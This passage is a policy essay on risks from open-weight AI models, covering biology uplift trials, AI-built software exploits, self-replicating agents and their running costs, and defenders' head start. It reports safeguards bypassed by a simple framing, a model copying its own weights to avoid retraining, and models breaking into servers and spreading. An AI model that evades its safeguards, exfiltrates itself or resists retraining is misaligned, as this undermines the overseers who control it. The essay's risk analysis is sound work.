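*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from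 its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The participants had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

76 participants were randomly assigned to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, with the misuse filters switched off. All participants took a four-hour course on using such models before being assigned to a group.

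The main test was whether a participant completed all three middle tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The null result does not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI. The AI group also succeeded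 about six days sooner.

The trial was easier in some ways than an attack would be. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, nobody had to hide anything, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might make better use of the models than the AI group, 40 percent of whom never uploaded a photo to one.

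The trial's implications for late 2026 are less clear. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention a specialized biology system, released since the trial, that makes far fewer. Better models may help less with handling cells, a skill that people can learn well by watching someone else. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

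Models stronger than those in the trial are now free to download. One is GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) rated about level with a closed model released nearly four months after the trial ended. The trial is good evidence that practical work held novices back in 2025, but it does not rule out that models now help them much more. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

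The effect of AI on planning was already large in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory trial, since a person can write a correct procedure and still be unable to carry it out.

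Premise 2 therefore fails for novices because of the laboratory work, and even a free model does not change that. This is much less reassuring about people who already have laboratory experience and a laboratory to work in, since they may lack only some specialized knowledge that a cheap model can supply. Hong and colleagues also point out that their results may not hold once AI models work with tools that automate laboratory procedures.

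### Cyberattacks

The skills that hackers used to need are quickly becoming easier to obtain. One is working out what flaw a security update repairs in order to attack people who have not installed it yet. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws of this kind. Companies are often slow to install updates because they have to test them first and may have to take systems offline. Anthropic says that few people had the skill to turn an update into an exploit, but that in June 2026 its closed model Mythos Preview did so for 8 of 18 recent Firefox updates without human help.

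By October an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code some time before the fixed version reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

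The $1,000 covers only the successful attack on each version and excludes setup. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent around $100,000 more on Google's Chrome and never broke into it. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so the next attack may be more expensive. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week. If every version were as vulnerable as those six, maintaining a working exploit all year would cost about $52,000.

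The model's safeguards didn't stop the work either. Ament and colleagues described it as a security exercise, and no provider blocked it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but their results are consistent with Ament and colleagues' experience.

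Being able to read files on someone's computer is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The attacker has to get people to visit the page before their browsers update. The stolen passwords then have to give access to an organization whose failure would hurt many people, such as a hospital group or an electricity company. Once inside, the attacker has to reach the systems that matter before the security staff notice, and do damage that the victims cannot quickly undo. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker would probably have to do all this in many places at about the same time, because the first victims would warn the rest.

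The 2017 attack with the tool stolen from the National Security Agency gives some idea of how much those later steps matter. Anyone could download the tool, but the attackers who did the damage had links to the Russian military. One case cannot show that only a state could have done it, but it does show that access to a working exploit does not by itself give someone the ability to use it on that scale.

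AI agents are also getting better at the later steps. Kimi K3 once completed AISI's entire simulated attack on a corporate network, and the cheapest model's runs on that test cost little more than a dollar each. A real company may well be harder to attack than a network with deliberate weaknesses, but a criminal doesn't need a model for every step. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an underground economy already supplies access to hacked networks, ways to move money, and hacking tools. He thinks no single task holds most attackers back, so agents that help a little with every task could make a large difference.

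Premise 2 is closer to true for this danger than for the other two. Nearly everything an attacker still needs is work that people do at a computer, and the price of that work is falling.

### An AI that spreads by itself

In 2024 METR described a danger it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this threat model as one in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent would need money or hardware, the skill to set itself up on a new machine, some way to stay there, and a copy of its own weights, which would be the easiest of these to get if the weights are public. Each copy could then repeat the process, so people would have to find and switch off every copy to stop it.

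AISI tests models on simplified versions of these steps. The success rate of the best models rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

Air and colleagues tested these steps together by instructing models to break into a server, copy a model's weights onto it and start a working copy there. Open-weight models succeeded in a minority of attempts. The best closed model tested succeeded in most, though it installed an open-weight model's weights rather than its own. In one run, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card spread across four machines on three continents in under three hours without human help.

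The test was much easier than the real internet would be. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defenses, and the login details were easier to reach than usual. Air and colleagues also told the model where to find its target and made sure the target had suitable AI chips. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and the researchers think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

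A spreading AI would leave traces, such as very large file transfers and chips that are suddenly busy. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) expects the covert spread of today's large models to be easy to detect because of their size, although better hardware and methods could change that. Air and colleagues are less confident. AI companies move large models around all the time, so the traces stand out less, and each new copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes ten days to discover an intrusion.

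Copying alone would not make such an AI more capable. Hintze explains that copies of a weight file are exact, so natural selection has no variation to work on. He also tested a method in which a model trains its own successor, and concludes that this is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

By late 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to spread. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, but only after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Whether a model would try to spread on its own matters less if its weights are open, because a person can instruct it to.

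The only serious incident outside the laboratory so far came in 2026, when OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that the intrusion chained several exploits to gain increasing access. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the incident to explain that AI systems have broken out of their developers' confinement and into other people's systems, but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

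### The cost of 10,000 copies

A handful of stray copies would be a nuisance, but thousands would make METR's threat model much more worrying. Suppose someone wants to run 10,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, whose weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight has 640 GB, enough for the weights with 140 GB to spare. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so the server would rent for $20 to $32 an hour.

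The total depends heavily on whether copies can share a server. One set of weights can serve many agents at once, as long as each agent has its own working memory. If each needs 7 GB of that memory, 20 agents fit on one server, though each may run more slowly.

| | One copy per server | Twenty copies per server |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10,000 | 500 |
| H100 chips | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| Rent per hour | $200,000 to $320,000 | $10,000 to $16,000 |
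| Rent per year | $1.8 to $2.8 billion | $88 to $140 million |
| Rent per copy per hour | $20 to $32 | $1.00 to $1.60 |
| Power for the chips, at 700 watts each | 56 megawatts | 2.8 megawatts |

With shared servers, an escaped AI would need to earn only $1.60 an hour per copy to cover its costs, which is less than many people earn for simple online work. Lack of money might not limit it for long if it could find customers or victims. Renting 4,000 chips would be harder, because someone has to open the accounts, and at the end of 2025 models could not reliably pass the identity checks. A private group could pass them, but it would need around $100 million a year and would have to explain to the cloud companies what it was doing.

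Fully separate copies are harder to hide and cost 20 times as much as 20 agents sharing one server. They are also harder to get rid of, since shutting down the shared server would stop all 20 agents at once.

All of this becomes cheaper if the group waits. If the price of the same ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year, the bill for the shared servers would drop from $88–140 million to about $9–28 million after one year and $1–6 million after two. Part of that drop would come from smaller models that match the old one, so the group would also need fewer chips.

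### When having the weights is not enough

The example assumes that a copy is useful when it runs at an ordinary pace. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if future models owe their ability mainly to long reasoning and need, say, 100 times as much computing for each task. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. In the example, $88 to $140 million a year would support 100 copies, and 10,000 copies would cost $9 to $14 billion a year.

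Ord concludes that in such a world it would matter somewhat less who has the weights. Someone who steals or downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay the full price of running it, which is nearly the whole cost for an attacker who needs thousands of agents. A government could therefore concentrate more on the companies that own large numbers of chips.

He makes an exception for people who want very good answers to a few questions, such as those about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford to let a model reason for a long time, since a $10 conversation that becomes 100 times as expensive still costs only $1,000. If long reasoning makes weaker models good enough, these people could use more models to cause harm. The cost of heavy inference therefore limits large cyberattacks and escaped AIs much more than it limits someone who needs advice on a weapon.

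Epoch AI, replying to a related essay by Ord, argued that high running costs may not last. It estimates that these costs fall 5- to 10-fold each year, which would cancel out a 100-fold increase in the cost of a task in two to three years. Ord could still be right about the period just after an ability appears, when only well-funded organizations could use it on a large scale, even if anyone could download the model. But this would only delay wider use, and a government that relied on the delay would have to use the time to prepare other measures.

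### Who could act without an organization

A cheap model already lets one person with a modest budget carry out computer break-ins that used to take a rare expert. Most such attacks steal data or money. For now, disabling hospitals or power supplies across a country still seems to require a team, though its members need no special premises or materials and may never meet. Better AI agents could take over their jobs one at a time. Cyberattacks also give outsiders fewer signs to notice in advance than the other dangers do.

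Almost everyone would still need more than a model to make a biological weapon. A novice would need somewhere to work, months of practice and materials that a supplier might ask about. The main exception is a trained biologist with a laboratory, who might not need an organization and whose purchases might look routine.

An escaped AI does not need a human organization to keep a few copies running on hacked machines. Running a large population of powerful models would take hundreds of servers, which somebody owns and pays to power. At 2026 prices, this requirement is the hardest to hide, but falling inference costs reduce it faster than any other.

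Authorities may fail to stop even an organization that people could notice. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed its anthrax in 1993, neighbors complained to the authorities about a foul smell from the building, but nobody found out what the cult was doing there. The police did not begin mass raids on its premises until two days after the subway attack.

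## The head start of the leading developers and what defenders can do with it

The authorities may not find a dangerous group in time, so people also need defenses that make an attack fail or limit the damage. Premise 3 is that these defenses do not catch up during the head start, before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. A test of this premise came in 2026, when a hacking ability that one company announced in April was free to download about five months later.

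### Why the largest spenders get there first

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones, because anyone who spends the same amount as last year gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It holds for every budget, so the developer with the largest budget stays ahead and usually reaches a new ability first.

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, on which capability rises by *k* = 0.168 for each unit of log compute, gives a rough idea of the size of this lead. Suppose one developer spends $100 million and another spends $1 million, and both use the same chips and methods. The first can afford 100 times as much compute, so the gap between them is

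*k* log 100 = 0.168 × 4.6 ≈ 0.77

Better methods and cheaper chips raise both developers equally, by about 0.35 a year in total, so this gap stays the same. At that rate, the smaller developer needs 2.2 years to reach the larger one's current level, and the larger one gains another 0.77 in that time.

In practice the gap may grow, because the largest developers keep raising their budgets. If the larger budget grew 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds for leading models, and the smaller one stayed fixed, the gap would widen by 0.21 each year. The leaders can also hire more of the best researchers and keep their methods secret. None of this matters for a model once its developer publishes the weights.

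Some dangerous abilities may be cheap to develop even at the start. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or $1,000 worth of compute at GPT-4's price per FLOP. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. If such a specialized model turned out to be dangerous, the largest companies would have no head start.

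### When the lead protects other people

A head start is of little use if the leading developers don't know that their model has a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss such an ability in testing and learn about it only after many people have the model. If the leaders notice in time, they can use their better models to build protection against the weaker models that will follow. They can also run many more copies of their models than a small group can afford.

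The advantage of a better model shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer buys a noticeably better one. If models for designing pathogens reached a similar limit, small developers would catch up, and defenders would have to rely on greater numbers or on defenses they had already built. In software, a ceiling might help defenders, because a program has a limited number of flaws. If defenders fixed them all, an attacker with an equally good model would find none.

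Even a large lead may not help in a field that favors the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Defenders may also need legal permission to act. An AI system that protects a hospital's network needs access to that network, and one that looks for attempts to manipulate people may have to read their private messages.

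Loss of control is a harder case for defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and prepare a strategy. But it also says that nobody currently knows how to make AI systems reliably share human goals. If the leading developers' own models are the first that nobody can control, their head start gives them no safe tool for defense.

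### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner agrees that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that societies are not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

Her reason is that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach over time. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters, but to stop novices from making smallpox, it has to restrict one particular level of ability, which more people can reach every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment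 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling real nuclear weapons has been enormously costly, and has worked to some extent only because they depend on enriched uranium.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can be longer than the head start because it begins when experts can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying wide release. Toner favors modest delays in release and opposes only trying to make them permanent.

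Her suggested defenses against hacking include teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, they include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

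Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more systematic version. They take as given which AI abilities exist and who has them, and look for ways to reduce the harm that follows. An attack on a power grid shows the three points at which a government can still act:

- Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. International agreements on prosecution, for example, make it riskier to attack from abroad.
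- Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to detect intruders and warn each other about new methods.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for instance with backup equipment and a plan for quick repairs.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to supplement controls on AI models, because they expect those controls to weaken as the number of developers grows. Adaptation also preserves more of the benefits of AI. A model that refuses every question about virology can't help a medical student study the subject, but good protective equipment makes a hospital safer without restricting what the student can ask.

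### Defenses that take longer than the lag

The obvious objection to both proposals is that the buffer may be too short. A defense is ready when

time to develop + time to install ≤ time available

For hacking, AISI calls the open-weight lag a "preparation time" for defenders and puts it at four to seven months. Many defenses take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast. Giving half the world's people a first dose took most of another year. A new power grid or hospital computer system can take even longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

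Toner accepts this objection. She thinks the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, and that several new dangers could arrive at once if AI progresses very quickly. She also says someone might find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Something close to this happened a year later, when Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from a base model that anyone could already download.

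The objection is strongest for defenses that nobody can start on until the exact threat is known, such as a vaccine for a virus that does not exist yet. A government can begin on stockpiles, backups and spare equipment years before a model has the dangerous ability, so whether four to seven months is enough depends a good deal on what people did earlier. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for novices making known pathogens. If open-weight models reached o3's level of virology skill by early 2026, as their general scores suggest, the buffer lasted less than a year for the advice part of that work.

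### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. FIR Risk's *The April Inflection* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase among the partners. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and expanded its own program for defenders to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

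Anthropic said in its announcement that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in almost all software.

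Defenders used the head start to find and fix many software flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix as many Firefox flaws in 30 days as it would normally fix in 14 months.

After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a fix, and every user has to install it before attackers work out the flaw from the fix and build an exploit. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June, Mythos Preview worked from 21 updates to the core of Windows, without the source code, and built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits when their safeguards were off, but fewer. Rushing out more fixes therefore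 gives attackers more to work from, and leaves users who update slowly worse off for a while.

By late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the US government also put Mythos under export controls that month, and Anthropic withdrew it entirely. This presumably shortened defenders' head start.

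### GLM-5.3 becomes free to download

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Axios reported that day that the company would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Only selected partners could use it in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills.

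Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations must register before using the models best at hacking.

The head start had lasted a little under five months, counting from the April announcement. Z.ai's review took up two weeks of that time, but Fasano and colleagues still got past the company's safeguards with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

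GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in at least one test. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was less impressive on long attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). No open model had done better in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models had.

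### October 2026

In the second half of October, so many serious flaws became public within a few days that people began calling the month "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected over 70 percent of the internet, because so many websites run on the programming language PHP.

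Defenders found PHP2Shell using closed models. The security company Calif, working in an OpenAI program to fix widely used software, and Wiz, which belongs to Google, discovered the two flaws independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already noticed one of them, but the PHP developers set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it, a step AI models are good at.

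News of the flaws then leaked before a fix was ready, and the developers moved the release forward by a day, to October 21. The PHP Foundation says that Calif also let out a video of the exploit working and that another company, Chainguard, published the fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official fix came out. Some organizations had taken their websites offline as a precaution, and Silcock lists British government sites and Japanese banking systems among those affected. Others thought the danger was exaggerated, because AI models sometimes "prove" an exploit by assuming that the server is already insecure.

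Four days after the fix, an attacker used PHP2Shell together with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack, based on an investigation by the security company Dream, which suspects the attacker has links to China. The attacker found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, got version information from about 5,000, and filtered these by country and version to 240 targets. Three of the 25 servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and from there the attacker stole login details.

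GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, also had a flaw of the highest severity that had been present in twelve years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used another GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system. Even before October, published flaws were running 46 percent above a February forecast by an international association of security teams. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* warns that only part of this increase is new risk, since some of it comes from clearing a backlog of old reports.

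### Which incidents involved open models

There is surprisingly little evidence that open-weight models caused these events. The summer's best-known incidents involved closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, although researchers also reported an incident involving the open-weight Kimi K3. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) also attributed the summer's attacks to leading models still in development.

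| Event in 2026 | AI models the reports name | Role of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Closed models | None in the attack; Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense |
| Discovery of PHP2Shell | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | None |
| Attack on 25 servers | Claude Code, DeepSeek, Kimi | Possible |
| Break-in at a European government agency | Signs of an AI agent, no model named | Unknown |
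| Attack on Alpine Linux's GitLab server | None | Unknown |

In the attack on the 25 servers, Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. This doesn't establish which model wrote the exploit. It also doesn't show that the attacker had downloaded any weights, since the developers of DeepSeek and Kimi also sell access through their own servers.

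The European case is weaker still. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that the attacker reached password data within two hours and formatted its command output so that an AI model could read it. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that investigated, first linked the break-in to PHP2Shell but later withdrew that claim. None of these reports names GLM-5.3.

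This lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Companies that run closed models sometimes report misuse, but nobody can report what someone does with GLM-5.3 on a private server. Attacks with open models will therefore be underreported compared with attacks with closed ones.

### "More or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, had argued since April that people were exaggerating the danger. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* acknowledged even then that the case about hacking was more concrete than earlier scares. On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration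 of existing trends.

PHP2Shell came two weeks later. In his October 30 reflection, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Some critics had objected that nobody serious ever predicted a true disaster, and he answered by quoting Wiblin from April.

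The events of October do not refute Lambert's argument. Most of them would have happened without any open-weight model, because defenders using closed models found the flaws and people revealed them early by mistake. The known damage, mostly outages, stolen credentials and espionage, also falls far short of the destabilization he was arguing against.

His inference from GLM-5.3 to Mythos is weaker. GLM-5.3 became public after defenders had spent almost five months finding flaws with Mythos and GPT-5.5. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as Mozilla and Microsoft. CryptoSlate argues that if attackers had had such a model first, they could have collected many Firefox flaws and combined them before Mozilla fixed any. If September was quiet because the head start worked, it is little evidence of what would happen without one. One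 month is also a short time to judge by, since a careful attacker may spend longer than that inside a network before doing anything visible.

People also disagree about whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the institutions they attack. Both have a point, since a large software company can put a new open model to work within days, while a small hospital depends on suppliers and may not update for months. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they agree that it can also help defenders.

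Premise 3 looks doubtful so far for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview. Defenders had not fully caught up by October, when Ament and colleagues' attacks still worked on Firefox, one of the programs that had received the most attention. But nothing publicly known by the end of that month would justify watching everyone with a computer. This result covers only one jump in ability. The closed models have improved since April, and defenders will have to repeat this work before open models match them, perhaps with less time.

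### Why biology is different

Software is unusually easy to defend with a better model. Owners can use the model to find the same flaws an attacker would, test a fix in hours and send it to every user over the internet. In April, a few dozen organizations could protect hundreds of millions of people by repairing their own products. There is no comparable way to protect the human body, since even a good vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics.

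Defenders against hackers can also recover from some successful attacks. Dream got a copy of the attacker's exploit from the 25 captured servers and used it to warn the vendor whose firewalls were vulnerable. Owners can restore a damaged computer from a backup. If the first successful biological attack started a pandemic, people would learn from it as well, but only after many had died. A record of many small attacks that did tolerable damage is therefore poor evidence about a danger where a single successful attack could kill many people.

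A model's safeguards protect no better against misuse in biology than against hacking once its weights are public. The Next Web reports that, in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons.

Defenders have more time to prepare against biological attacks than against hacking, because a novice with a model for biology still has months of laboratory work ahead, while someone who downloads a model for hacking can start the same day. This extra time helps only if governments use it for measures that work against pathogens nobody has seen yet. With enough funding, DNA order screening and mask stockpiles can be in place within a year or two. Flu is only one family of viruses, yet researchers have worked for decades on a vaccine against all its strains without success.

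## How many actors could and would build a dangerous system

Because defenses against a biological attack can take years to build, the risk in the meantime depends on how many people could carry one out and how many of them would want to. Premise 4 is that among many capable actors, some will act. Rough counts of capable actors range from a few dozen to many millions, depending on whether they have to train a model, only run one, or also have a laboratory. It is much harder to estimate how likely any one of them is to act.

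### Who could train a dangerous model

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a mark GPT-4 was the first to pass. They came from only 12 developers, including the oil company Aramco and the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Another 22 models may have passed the mark. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI inferred some figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

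There are probably more such developers now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and 24 above 10²⁶. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. If developers still average just under three models each, 77 models would come from about 28 developers. There would be fewer developers if the established companies now train more models each.

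A count from another part of the industry is similar. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, found 27 laboratories that had trained and released a commercial video model since 2024. This gives an idea of how many organizations are willing to pay for an expensive model of their own, though video models are not dangerous in the relevant sense.

Counts based on compute can miss developers who reach a dangerous ability with less compute. When the European Union drafted its AI law, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute and was a reasonable guide to ability. Epoch AI points out that developers now get much of their progress from distillation, synthetic data and post-training. A fair estimate is that a few dozen organizations could train a strong model from scratch. Hundreds might be able to add a dangerous ability to a published model, but that number is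 a guess.

The number of developers who can reach a fixed level of training compute grows quickly. In Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2017, and 32 had by 2022. By May 2025, there were at least 324, including likely cases. Training a model that large costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). The group near the largest training run grows much more slowly, if at all. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year to be within a factor of ten of that run through 2028.

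### Who could run one, and who has everything else

Far more people can run a strong model than can train one. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers (Patience, *Patience on AI*, October 2026). People who can't afford the computers can rent hardware. At least millions of people could therefore run a strong model, and 10 million is a convenient round figure.

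Most of them have never tried. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with over 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of downloads, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). A smaller but still large group knows how to alter a model. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. One person can publish many models, so the number of developers is smaller, perhaps in the tens of thousands.

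For a biological weapon, someone also needs a laboratory and practice. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people could use a dangerous new genetic technique. Articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 had about 1.56 million authors, of whom about 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. These are upper estimates because some authors publish under more than one name.

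Few of those 180,000 people work with dangerous viruses, and fewer still could use a laboratory for months without a colleague asking questions. Sotos thinks that a few new inventions could quickly raise the number of people able to end civilization to 10,000. Ten thousand is also a reasonable guess for how many people could attempt a serious biological attack today with help from a good AI model, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

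Hackers don't publish their work under their own names, so nobody can count them from published papers. If a nationwide cyberattack still takes a team, hundreds of teams worldwide may be capable of one, including those that work for governments.

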